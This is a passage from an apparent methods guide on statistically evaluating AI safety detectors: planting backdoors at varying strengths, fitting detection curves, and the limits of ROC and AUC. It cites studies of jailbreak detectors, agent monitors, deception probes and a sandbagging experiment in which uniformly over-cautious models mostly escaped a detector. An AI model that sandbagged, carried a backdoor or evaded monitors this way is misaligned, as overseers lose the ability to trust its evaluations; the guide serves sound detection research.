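The gap between the average scores changed little between the planning data and the test data, so it did not cause the problem. The researchers suspect that the normal approximation breaks down for small samples and that their test is somewhat strict, but they did not separate the two causes. Adding a fixed margin of 40% to the formula's answer did not reliably solve the problem. In an earlier round, the power stayed clearly below 80% in two of the three valid combinations. Simulation could also be wrong. In another round, it produced no recommended size for one combination, although the formula's 190 texts gave a power of 99%.

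These experiments used small models and counted texts rather than models, so the figures of 54% to 86% would not apply to a test of a safety detector. But the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts for the nine combinations, and testers usually train similarly small numbers of models, so they should check a normal approximation before relying on it.

Planning can also show that an experiment is too small to reach statistical significance, whatever the result. The same researchers inserted test questions into a small model's training data in four ways, from exact copies to answers alone, using five seeds, each with a matched clean run. The four ways ranked in the same order with all five seeds. For each neighbouring pair in the ranking, the chance of such agreement by luck is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Correcting for three comparisons raises this to 9.4%, above the usual limit of 5%. That is the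 lowest value five seeds can give on this test, but six seeds in full agreement would have given 4.7%.

### When training is expensive

If a tester can afford only a few models, the first saving is on the number of prompts. For an average over prompts, the most efficient number per model is

*m* = √((*C* / *c*) × (1 − ρ) / ρ),

where *C* is the cost of training one model and *c* the cost of running the detector on one prompt. If training costs as much as 100 prompts and ρ is 0.3, the best number is about 15. Six models with 16 prompts each then cost about as much as five with 40, and the effective sample size rises from 15.7 to 17.5. The gain is small because training accounts for most of the cost. It would be larger for an auditing agent, whose runs can be expensive.

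Training small adapters takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein trained LoRA adapters for 43 steps on 5,400 examples, which let them cover 12 models of up to 671 billion parameters with two seeds and two kinds of code. But a detector may respond differently to adapters than to full fine-tuning, so a tester can train most replicates as adapters and check a few strengths with fully fine-tuned models.

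Saved checkpoints are another source of models that takes little extra compute. A single run can provide several strengths if the tester measures strength by the amount of training. However, checkpoints from the same run share a seed and a dataset, so a seed that makes one easy to detect may make them all easy to detect. Five checkpoints from each of six runs give six independent sets of results, not 30 independent models.

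The tester can also train models in stages. To locate a curve, they might start with the coarse pilot, fit a rough curve, and train the next few models at the strengths where the estimate is least certain. This works best if they set the total number of models, or a target width for the interval, in advance, because stopping as soon as the curve looks good would favour lucky results.

In a certification test that requires 29 detections out of 29, the tester can train one model at a time and stop at the first miss, because the detector has already failed. Stopping early does not change the detector's chance of passing. Detector A, which detects 77% of models at a strength of 10%, would fail after about four models on average, and testing a detector with a 90% detection rate would take about ten.

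If the budget still allows only five models at one strength, the tester should report the count and its wide interval. Five detections out of five are compatible with true rates from 48% to 100%. Running the detector on another thousand prompts from the same five models would not narrow that range.

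## Fitting the detection curve

A fitted curve combines the counts from all the strengths in a test, and the tester reads S50 and S95 from it. The curve describes the detector at one decision threshold, and a different threshold would give a different curve.

### The four parameters

The logistic detection curve is

*p*(*s*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(*x* − α))),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of detection at strength *s* and *x* is the logarithm of *s*. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of *x* is a doubling of strength.

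| Parameter | Meaning | Models that tell the tester most about it |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The floor: the chance of a flag at zero strength | Clean models |
| 1 − λ | The ceiling: the chance of detection at very high strength | Models far above the steep part |
| α | The midpoint: the log strength at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling | Models near the middle |
| β | The slope: how quickly detection rises with each doubling | Models on both sides of the middle |

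Researchers who study the senses use the same formula. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, γ is how often a person reports a light when there is none, and λ is how often they miss a bright one.

*Probit Analysis* (Finney, 1952), a handbook written mainly around insecticide tests, explains the S shape by differences in tolerance. Each insect dies at any dose above its own tolerance, so the curve shows the share of insects whose tolerance is below each dose. By analogy, each model replicate has a dose above which the detector would catch it. The curve is steep when these doses are similar and becomes shallower the more they vary.

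To find the strength at which detection reaches a given probability *p*, the tester solves the formula for *x*:

*x* = α + (1/β) × ln((*p* − γ) / (1 − λ − *p*)).

With no floor and a ceiling of 100%, S50 is the midpoint. Otherwise the two can differ. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 100%, for example, the detection rate at the midpoint is 55%. Some fields use the midpoint as their threshold, as *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* does for hearing, so a report should state which one it gives.

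The slope also needs a unit, because 1.43 per doubling is the same slope as 2.07 per unit of natural logarithm or 4.76 per tenfold increase.

### Maximum likelihood, step by step

Suppose a tester trains 20 models at each of five strengths to test a third invented detector, C. The tester also runs C on 60 clean models, and it flags none of them.

| Strength | Doublings from 10% | Models detected | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
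|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −2 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 5.4% |
| 5% | −1 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80.8% |
| 40% | 2 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 94.6% |

The fitted rates come from the curve under which these counts are most probable, which is the maximum-likelihood fit. A computer finds it as follows:

1. Choose trial values for the four parameters and calculate *p* at each strength.
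2. At each strength, calculate *k* ln *p* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*), where *k* is the number of models detected out of *n*. This is the logarithm of the chance of that count, apart from a constant.
3. Do the same for the clean models, with γ in place of *p*.
4. Add up the results to get the log-likelihood.
5. Adjust the parameters until the log-likelihood stops rising.

Step 3 uses the clean models to help estimate the floor, γ. The detector flagged none of the 60, so their log-likelihood term is zero if γ = 0 and 60 × ln 0.95 = −3.08 if γ = 5%. The clean results are therefore about 22 times less probable with a floor of 5% than with a floor of zero. For detector C, the best-fitting values of γ and λ are both zero.

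The counts are symmetric around 10%, so S50 is 10%. The log-likelihood is −43.5 at a slope of β = 1, −41.8 at β = 1.43 and −43.7 at β = 2. The best value is 1.43, and the other two make the data five to six times less probable. A slope of 1.43 means that each doubling of strength multiplies the odds of detection by about 4.2, for example from 1:1 at a strength of 10% to 4.2:1 (81%) at 20%.

The standard errors, calculated from how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak, are 0.19 doublings for the midpoint (S50) and 0.26 for the slope (β). The 95% intervals are 7.7% to 13% for S50 and 0.92 to 1.95 for β.

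Real counts would rarely lie this close to a curve. Even if the fitted curve were the true one, a tester would get exactly these five counts only about once in 850 tests. *The psychometric function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001), a guide to fitting such curves to data on human perception, warns that a fit can be suspiciously close. One possible cause is that an experimenter dropped outliers without reporting it.

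### Why S50 is well pinned down and S95 is not

The fitted S95 is about 41.5%. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 74%, much wider than the interval for S50.

S50 lies in the middle of the tested strengths, so an error in the slope β hardly changes it. S95 is ln 19 / β = 2.94 / β doublings above S50, a distance that depends entirely on the slope. It is 2.05 doublings at the best estimate of β, 3.2 at the lower limit and 1.5 at the upper limit. With S50 held at 10%, S95 would be just over 90% at the lower limit and 28% at the upper limit. About four fifths of the variance in S95 comes from uncertainty about the slope.

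The distance grows more when the slope is too low than it shrinks when the slope is too high, so the interval should extend further upwards than downwards, even on a logarithmic scale. The standard approximation ignores this. Finney gives a more exact method and a rule for when to use it, based on the quantity

*g* = (1.96 × standard error of β / β)².

When *g* is well below 0.1, the two methods nearly agree. For detector C, *g* is 0.13, so the tester should report the exact interval for S95, which is about 27% to 99%. The exact interval for S50 is 7.6% to 13.2%, almost the same as before.

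Four times as many models at each strength, 400 in all, would narrow the exact interval for S95 to about 32% to 59%.

### Correcting for a floor

Now suppose that detector C had flagged 3 of the 60 clean models, so that the floor is about 5%. Some of the planted models it flagged would then have been flagged anyway. If false alarms and real detections occur independently, the share that the detector caught because of the signal is

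(observed − γ) / (1 − γ).

| Strength | Observed rate | Corrected for a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 78.9% |
| 40% | 95% | 94.7% |

The correction matters most for weak signals. The one detection at 2.5% strength is no more than the tester would expect from false alarms alone. With the floor set at 5%, the slope of the fitted curve rises from 1.43 to 1.58 and its midpoint moves from 10% to 10.9%. The whole curve, including the floor, reaches 50% detection at a strength of 10.4% and 95% detection at 38.6%.

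Toxicologists call this Abbott's formula, after a 1925 paper on insecticides, although Finney notes that two other researchers had used it a year earlier. They need it because some insects die during a test even without poison. Finney warns against correcting the rates and then fitting them as if they were raw data, because a floor also reduces the information each model gives about the curve. At a strength of 2.5%, a model tested with a 5% floor gives about 39% of the information it would give without one. An observed rate below the floor produces a negative corrected rate. This has no meaning as a probability, but Finney keeps it in the calculation because dropping it would bias the fit.

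A simpler approach is to leave the observed counts alone and estimate γ along with the other parameters. Caprio, Malaquias and Reisig (2024), in *A Bayesian approach to the analysis of dose–response data*, compared the two approaches on 200 simulated datasets. A standard score for comparing statistical models favoured estimating the floor within the fit in 196 of them. They conclude that data from the treated insects also contain a good deal of information about the floor, some of which the correction discards. The same applies to detector C, which flagged only one of the 20 models at 2.5%, so a joint fit would put the floor slightly below 5%.

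### The same fit on a real assay

In *Development and validation of a fast quantitative real-time PCR assay*, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how few copies of African swine fever DNA their test could detect. They ran 96 reactions at each of five concentrations, and 48 blanks with no viral DNA. None of the blanks tested positive.

| Copies per reaction | Positive reactions | Fitted rate |
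|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 43% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 91% |
| 10 | 97.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

They fitted a probit curve, which has almost the same shape as a logistic one, and found a 95% detection limit of 6.9 copies, with an interval of 5.4 to 9.9. Refitting their counts gives the same limit and the fitted rates in the table. The observed rates differ from the curve by up to 4 percentage points, which is normal scatter for 96 replicates.

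The upper end of the assay's interval is 1.8 times the lower end, compared with 3.7 times for detector C's S95. The assay's interval is narrower partly because it is based on more tests, 480 against 100. It also helped that the assay was tested just below and just above its detection limit, at 5 and 10 copies, while detector C was not tested at any level above its S95.

A nominal concentration of 1 copy per reaction is an average. By chance, about 37% (*e*⁻¹) of reactions would contain no copy, so even a perfect test would find only about 63% positive. Failed plantings lower a safety detector's curve in the same way.

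The limit of 6.9 copies applies to only one of the seven groups of virus strains. In two of the others, the test found 43 of 48 samples (89.6%) at 10 copies, where the fitted curve predicts about 98%. The 95% limit for those two groups is probably between 10 and 20 copies. A tester who plants several kinds of backdoor should likewise fit a separate curve for each kind before combining them.

### A jump from none to all

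If a detector catches 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20 models at the five strengths, there is no best-fitting slope, because a steeper one always fits better. The midpoint could be almost anywhere between 10% and 20%. Software may give a warning, or it may report an enormous slope with an even larger standard error.

At least two strengths need to have both hits and misses. If only one does, as with counts of 0, 0, 7, 20 and 20, a vertical step at 10% still fits perfectly.

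Even without a fitted slope, the exact binomial calculation shows that the detection rate is at most 17% at a strength of 10% and at least 83% at 20%. S50 must therefore be between 10% and 20%, and a logistic curve would need a slope of at least about 3.2 per doubling. If that is precise enough, the tester can report the range and stop. Otherwise, the next models should have strengths between the two levels, such as 12%, 14% and 17%. Lelle's apparent jump turned out to be a gradual rise once the data included more strengths in between.

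### A ceiling below 95%

If the detector never catches more than 90% of models, however strong the signal, no S95 exists, because the formula for *x* would require the logarithm of a negative number. This ceiling can occur because one planting in ten fails, or because the detector cannot find some kinds of trigger. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 models with half of their training data poisoned, so a ceiling below 95% is a realistic possibility.

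A tester who fixes the ceiling at 100% will still get a value for S95, but it will be meaningless, and the rest of the curve will be distorted too. Wichmann and Hill show that a single error can be enough to distort the fit. Their imaginary observer does a visual task in six blocks of 50 trials. At the strongest stimulus, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, this error reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When the fit can lower the ceiling, it puts λ at 1.4%, and the slope is almost unchanged at 1.062.

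One error has so much influence because the curve gives it a probability near zero. A miss where the curve predicts 99.99% detection lowers the log-likelihood by 9.2, and if the ceiling is fixed, only flattening the whole curve can avoid this loss. Wichmann and Hill note that the same thing can happen at the floor in yes/no tasks. If a tester fixes γ at zero, one false alarm on a model with a very weak signal can flatten the curve.

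In their simulations, fixing the ceiling at 100% made the estimated slope up to 30% too low when observers made occasional errors of this kind. Collecting more data only narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Estimating λ largely solved the problem, but 120 trials were still too few for reliable results with some choices of stimulus strengths, and Detector C's test has only 100 models.

Wichmann and Hill restrict λ to between 0 and 6%, because they think an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. That limit is too tight for a safety detector, because its ceiling is one of the things the tester wants to measure. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* describes a similar case, in which some children could not do the task well even with the largest difference in pitch. The researchers let λ go as high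 as 60% and treated the ceiling as a measure of how hard the task was.

A wide range for λ helps only if there are enough models at high strengths. Misses at the highest level tested do not prove that the curve has levelled off, since it may still be rising. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of decision-making, likewise does not treat errors on the easiest stimuli alone as evidence of a ceiling. To see a plateau, a tester needs at least two levels with similar detection rates.

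Detector C's data are not enough to tell whether its ceiling is 100% or lower. The best fit has a ceiling of 100%, but a curve with a ceiling of 95% makes the same counts only 1.2 times less probable, and that curve has no S95 because it never reaches 95%. The interval of 27% to 99% for S95 therefore assumes that C can catch every model if the signal is strong enough. To rule out a ceiling of 95% or lower, the tester would need about 59 detections in a row at a very high strength.

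If the detection curve has a ceiling below 95%, the tester should report the ceiling's value and interval. They can also report the strength at which detection reaches, say, 90% of the ceiling, but they should not call it S95.

### Extra variation between models

The fit assumes that every model at a given strength gives an independent result. If the models differ only in how easy they are to detect, the assumption still holds and the curve becomes shallower. The assumption fails when models share a trigger or a batch of training data. The counts then scatter more widely around the curve, and the intervals from the fit are too narrow.

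Finney gives an example in which grain beetles were exposed to ethylene oxide at ten concentrations. At two almost identical concentrations, the gas killed all 30 beetles in one batch and 23 of 30 in another. Finney measured the scatter with a chi-squared statistic, which should roughly equal its degrees of freedom (the number of groups minus the number of fitted parameters). It was 19.7 with 5 degrees of freedom, or 3.95 times the expected value.

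There was no sign that the curve had the wrong shape, so Finney multiplied all the variances by 3.95, which doubled the standard errors. The multiplier for a 95% interval also rose from 1.96 to 2.57, because five degrees of freedom give only a rough estimate of the scatter. Together these changes made the intervals 2.6 times as wide.

When a test has few strengths, the same adjustment can make the intervals too wide to be useful. Detector C's test has five strengths and two fitted parameters, which leaves three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier would be 3.18. If its counts were as scattered as the beetle counts, the interval for the slope would include zero, and the data could no longer put both an upper and a lower limit on S50. Finney advises estimating the scatter from several comparable experiments together.

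The chi-squared test is unreliable when the expected counts are small. Detector C's curve predicts about one detection at 2.5% and one miss at 40%, which are too few for the test. Wichmann and Hill recommend instead simulating many datasets from the fitted curve and checking how often the curve fits them at least as badly as it fits the real data.

Another remedy is to fit the extra variation as a parameter. Caprio and colleagues did this for insect data. In their comparison, the larger model did better on all 200 simulated datasets with strong extra variation. With little extra variation, the two models did equally well, so including an unneeded parameter did no harm.

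The estimate of the floor can have the same problem. Shelton, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested a leukaemia assay four times on each of 36 negative blood samples (*Performance characteristics of the first Food and Drug Administration (FDA)-cleared digital droplet*, 2022). Three of the 144 tests detected the marker, and all three were on the same sample. If the positives had fallen at random, all three would have been on one sample only about once in 3,400 times. The evidence about the floor is therefore closer to one positive sample in 36 than to three independent errors in 144.

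### A curve that falls again

A logistic curve with a positive slope can only rise, so it cannot fit results that rise and then fall, like the 17%, 77% and 7% that Yan and colleagues reported for Meta Classifier at low, default and high training intensity. If a tester treated these as three equally spaced strengths with equal numbers of models, the best logistic fit would be a nearly flat line with a slightly negative slope, predicting 39%, 34% and 29%. That fit would not show that the detector works well only at the default setting.

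A plot of the raw rates shows this immediately, so the tester should make one before fitting anything. After fitting, they should look at the differences between observed and fitted rates in order of strength. In this example, the observed rate is far below the line, then far above it, then far below it again. Random scatter would not usually produce such large differences in this pattern, and multiplying the variances would hide the problem.

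If detection rises over enough levels before it falls, the tester can fit a curve to those levels alone and state the range it covers. But they should choose the cut-off carefully, because dropping every level after the highest rate can make a chance dip look like a real fall. Testing more models at the levels around the peak will show whether the fall is real. If it is, detection may be 50% at two different strengths, and reporting only the lower one would wrongly suggest that every stronger signal is easier to find. With only three or four levels, it is better to report each level's detection rate and interval than to fit a more complicated curve.

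### Beyond the tested range

A fitted curve gives a detection rate for any strength, even one far from the data. If the tester leaves out detector C's results at 40% and refits the other four levels, S95 only moves from 41.5% to 42%. But it is now an extrapolation, and the exact interval runs from 25% to 149%. The upper limit is impossible, since a training set can't be more than 100% poisoned. Even a fit to the full dataset gives an impossible strength, 282%, for 99.9% detection.

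These intervals also depend on the curve having the right shape. The main alternative to the logistic is the probit curve, in which the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution. The two are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ in the tails, where the logistic curve approaches 0% and 100% more slowly. The next table compares them on the two datasets.

| | Logistic | Probit |
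|---|---|---|
| Detector C, S50 | 10% | 10% |
| Detector C, S95 | 41.5% | 39.5% |
| Detector C, S99 | 92% | 70% |
| Swine fever assay, 50% limit | 1.2 copies | 1.2 copies |
| Swine fever assay, 95% limit | 7.3 copies | 6.9 copies |
| Swine fever assay, 99% limit | 20 copies | 14 copies |

The choice between a logistic and a probit curve makes no practical difference to S50 and little to S95, but it changes S99 considerably. It also matters for very weak signals. At a strength of 0.5%, detector C's chance of detection is 0.2% under the logistic curve, about twelve times as high as under the probit curve.

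The data will seldom show which curve is right. Finney thought the probit had slightly more theoretical support, but that only very large datasets could distinguish the two. The probit curve fits Detector C's results slightly better, but even if the tester had trained 10,000 models and seen the same detection rates, the evidence would favour it by only about 3 to 1. A tester should choose one curve before seeing the results and, if a decision depends on S95 or S99, also report the other curve's estimate.

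To estimate an extreme point on the curve, Finney advises testing on both sides of it and getting about as much information from above as from below. For doses that nearly always work, one method is to keep testing at each dose until a fixed number of subjects have failed to respond, which means running more tests where failures are rarer.

For detector C, this would mean training many models. If the logistic curve is right, the tester would need about 5 models at a strength of 20% to see one miss, 19 at 40% and 75 at 80%. Seeing one miss at each strength would therefore take about 100 models, as many as the whole original test, and would still give only a rough estimate. A laboratory that cares about only one strength would do better to certify the detector at that strength, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curve.

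## ROC curves at each strength

A detection curve describes a detector at one decision threshold. If the detector gives scores and not only verdicts, a tester can use the same results to calculate its performance at every other threshold. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across these thresholds, with a separate curve for each strength.

### Building the curve

Suppose a tester runs a detector on ten clean models and on five models planted at one strength.

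| Models | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.55 |
| Planted | 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.80 |

The tester draws the curve as follows:

1. Start with the threshold above every score. The detector flags nothing, so the curve begins at 0% detection and 0% false positives.
2. Lower the threshold past one score at a time. Each planted model moves the curve up by a fifth, and each clean model moves it right by a tenth.
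3. Where a planted and a clean model have the same score, as at 0.35, move up and right together in a straight line.
4. Stop when the detector flags every model, at 100% on both axes.

At a threshold of 0.6, this detector catches two of the five planted models with no false alarms. At 0.4, it catches three with one false alarm, and at 0.19, it catches all five with four false alarms. Moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring scores changes neither count, so a test with *N* scores has at most *N* + 1 useful thresholds, as *A Modified AUC for Training Convolutional Neural Networks* points out.

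The tester calculates the AUC by comparing every planted model with every clean one, which makes 50 pairs. The planted models at 0.80 and 0.62 each outscore all ten clean models. The one at 0.48 outscores nine, the one at 0.35 outscores eight and ties with one, and the one at 0.20 outscores six. Counting the tie as half, the total is 43.5, which is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic. Dividing it by 50 gives an AUC of 0.87, the same as the area under the drawn curve.

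The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests backdoor detectors on whole models and also reports cross-entropy, which measures how well a detector's probabilities match the true labels. A detector that gave every backdoored model a 51% chance of having a backdoor and every clean model a 50% chance would have a perfect AUC, but its cross-entropy would be barely better than guessing.

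### Why each strength needs its own curve

For the next strength, the tester keeps the clean scores and replaces the planted ones. Suppose five models with twice the dose have scores of 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.92. Only one of the 50 pairs is now in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.98.

Putting all ten planted models on one curve gives an AUC of 0.925, halfway between 0.87 and 0.98. When all the strengths share the same clean models, the pooled AUC is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of planted models at each strength, so it depends on the tester's choice of strengths. If four fifths of the planted models had the higher strength, the same detector would get about 0.96.

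Using the same clean models for every curve reduces the training needed, but it also correlates the errors across the curves. If the clean models happen to score unusually high, the detector will look worse at every strength.

### From ROC curves to the detection curve

Signal detection theory gives a simple model of how the curves change with strength. Suppose the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution, and the scores of models planted at strength *s* follow one with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′(*s*), pronounced "d-prime".

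The tester chooses a false-positive rate, and this fixes the threshold. It lies *z* standard deviations above the clean average, where *z* is 1.645 for a rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%. A planted model scores above the threshold with probability

detection rate = Φ(d′(*s*) − *z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

The AUC follows from the same assumptions. The difference between a random planted score and a random clean one has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the planted score is higher with probability

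AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

The next table applies both formulas to a fourth invented detector, D, whose d′ rises by 1 for every 5 percentage points of poisoned data.

| Strength | d′ | AUC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 15% | 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

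Each row describes one ROC curve, and each of the last two columns is a detection curve. To get a detection curve from a family of ROC curves, the tester draws a vertical line at the chosen false-positive rate, reads the height where each ROC curve crosses it, and plots these heights against strength.

Changing a detector's threshold changes its detection curve. When D's false-positive rate is lowered from 5% to 1%, its S50 rises from 8.2% to 11.6% and its S95 from 16.4% to 19.9%. An S50 is therefore incomplete without its false-positive rate, and two published values are not comparable if they come from different rates.

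### What a high AUC can hide

At a strength of 10%, D has a high AUC of 0.92, but it misses more than a third of the planted models at a false-positive rate of 5% and almost two thirds at 1%. To catch 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would need an AUC of nearly 0.998.

The AUC is also the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. False-positive rates below 5% are only a twentieth of that range, so a detector that caught nothing below 5% and everything above it would still have an AUC of 0.95. One remedy is the partial AUC, which covers only the false-positive rates that a user would accept. D's average detection rate at this strength is just under half for false-positive rates between 0% and 5%.

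Two detectors with the same AUC can also differ greatly at a usable threshold if their planted scores have different spreads. In the next table, the AUC stays at 0.92 and only the spread changes.

| Spread of planted scores, compared with clean scores | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 45% | 7% |
| The same | 64% | 37% |
| Twice as wide | 78% | 66% |

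When the planted scores lie close together, most of them can fall just below the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case among detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. These detectors score prompts instead of models, but the statistics are the same. One detector was tested on a family of attacks that combine a fixed template with an added string of text. On Llama 2, it had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. The formula for normal scores of equal spread gives 73% for that AUC and false-positive rate. On Llama 3, the detector had an AUC of 0.918 and caught 1 attack in 500.

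The attacks on Llama 2 must have had very similar scores, because detection jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If all the attacks had exactly the same score, an AUC of 0.942 would mean that 5.8% of clean prompts scored higher, and detection would jump from 0% to 100% at a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Model replicates that share a trigger could also have very similar scores, and a slightly different threshold would then turn a failure into a success.

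A small difference in AUC can therefore accompany a large difference in detection. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks of this kind from different harmful requests. On these attacks, the Llama 2 detector had an AUC of 0.940 and caught 11%. Without the added string, the AUC was 0.979 and the detector caught 94%.

Tehabsim and colleagues found this pattern in 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model they tested, not counting a simple baseline. Each of the 11 had at least one sizeable family of attacks with an AUC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at a target of 5% false positives. At a target of 1%, no combination caught more than 42% of attacks on average over the 12 families.

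Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report a milder case in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Two of their probes for high-stakes conversations had AUCs of 0.962 and 0.968 on test data similar to the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first caught 40% of the high-stakes examples and the second caught 68%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set a target in advance that monitors of AI agents should catch at least 80% of cases at false-positive limits of both 5% and 10%. On one dataset, the best monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. A threshold stricter than the limit requires can cause part of such a shortfall. On new requests from a second dataset, a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives produced only about 2%, and the monitor caught 71% of cases.

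The AUC is still a reasonable measure when nobody intends to use the detector at a particular threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to compare how well different representations of a model's internal state separate lies from truthful statements, and leaves strict false-positive limits to later work. But someone who wants to use one of these detectors cannot tell from its AUC how many lies it would catch.

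### A canary test with an AUC of 0.90

The formulas closely match the results in *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026), which proposes a way to find out whether a company has trained a language model on someone's documents without permission. The owner hides "canaries" in the documents before releasing them, such as a rare word, an invented phrase or an identifier in a code comment. The owner later checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to text about these canaries than to similar control text.

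The code identifiers had the highest AUC, 0.903. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected 58.7% of the models trained on them. An AUC of 0.903 corresponds to a d′ of 1.84, for which the formula gives a detection rate of 58% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 31% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

However, Weinberg simulated these models by drawing normally distributed scores for 36,000 imaginary tests, half with canaries and half without. The close match with the formula is therefore expected and is not evidence that real models would behave this way.

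The effect of strength also comes from the simulator. When the share of documents with canaries rose from 0.1% to 10%, the AUC rose from 0.831 to 0.947. Weinberg had written such an increase into the equation that generates the scores, basing its size on earlier studies of memorisation. The results can help plan an experiment, for example by estimating how many models it would need, but only training real models can show whether the canaries work.

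The simulation illustrates the problem with pooling. The overall AUC was 0.892, close to the AUCs at the lowest and highest shares of canaries. But the detection rate at 5% false positives, averaged over the three simulated model sizes, was 38% at the lowest share and 73% at the highest. The overall AUC would badly mislead a document owner who marks few documents.

### Pooling unlike signals

Pooling is even more misleading when the planted signals differ in kind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance on a test. In this experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell a model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so it hid its usual willingness to answer harmful requests.

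Their detector uses statistical methods from school exams. The researchers used the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each of 196 harmful requests was to handle safely. They then checked whether a suspect model's answers were consistent with those estimates. A model that handles the difficult requests safely but fails on easy ones has an improbable pattern, like that of a pupil who copied some of the answers.

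They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 genuine models. With the plainest version of the system prompt, the results were:

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm ("targeted") | 10 of 11 |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 10 of 10 |
| On every request ("uniform") | 2 of 11 |

Targeted caution leaves an inconsistent pattern, whereas a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary but safer model. The samples are small, with exact confidence intervals of 59% to 99.8% for the targeted runs and 2% to 52% for the uniform ones. But if the detector were equally good at detecting both, a gap this large in favour of the targeted runs would appear only about once in 1,000 tests.

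Combining the targeted and uniform runs would give 12 detections out of 22, or 55%. That isn't the detection rate for either kind of run, and it would change with the proportion of each. A single ROC curve for both kinds would have the same problem at every threshold.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew a separate ROC curve for each row of the table, but each curve combined three versions of the system prompt. For uniform sandbagging, the detector flagged 35% of runs overall, but the rate was 18% and 20% with two of the versions and 70% with the third, which gave the model an incentive.

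The separate results also suggested adding a second test, which compared the model's overall level of caution with an earlier measurement of the same model. This test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. Flagging a model when either test does can only add false alarms, so the combined false-positive rate is at least 10%. The models were also prompted to sandbag, and a model trained to do so might be harder to catch.

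Pooling can also hide a signal that a detector catches every time. Tehabsim and colleagues included a baseline that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Llama 2, its average AUC over the 12 families of attacks was 0.574, only slightly better than chance. But it caught every attack that used the fixed template and the added string, even at a false-positive target of 1%.

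When the parts of a pooled test differ greatly in size, the largest part mostly determines the result. Bajwa and Poesio tested a deception probe on 54 examples from one dataset, where its AUC was 0.974, and on 742 from another, where it was 0.706. The AUC for the combined data was 0.722. AUC is calculated from pairs of one deceptive and one non-deceptive example. Because half the examples in each dataset were deceptive, only 0.5% of the pairs in the combined data came entirely from the smaller dataset, so its high AUC had little effect on the combined AUC.

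### How many models the curve needs

With 60 clean models, the false-positive rate on an ROC curve moves in steps of 1.7%. The curve has no data between 0% and 1.7%, so the tester cannot read the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from it, even by drawing a line between those two points.

Using the leftmost part of the curve, where the detector flags no clean models, doesn't solve the problem either, because it sets the threshold at the highest clean score, which varies widely from sample to sample. Suppose a detector has a d′ of 2 and each tester sets the threshold at the highest of their own 60 clean scores. In 95% of tests, the true false-positive rate would fall between 0.04% and 6%, and the detection rate between 9% and 67%.

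Bajwa and Poesio do not report detection at a 1% false-positive rate for datasets with fewer than 100 honest examples. That minimum is sensible but still low, because one false alarm among 100 clean models is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

The AUC uses every pair of models and is therefore more stable, but it has a sampling error too. *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene activity, sets out a formula for its standard error that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUC of *A* from *m* planted and *n* clean models,

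SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*),

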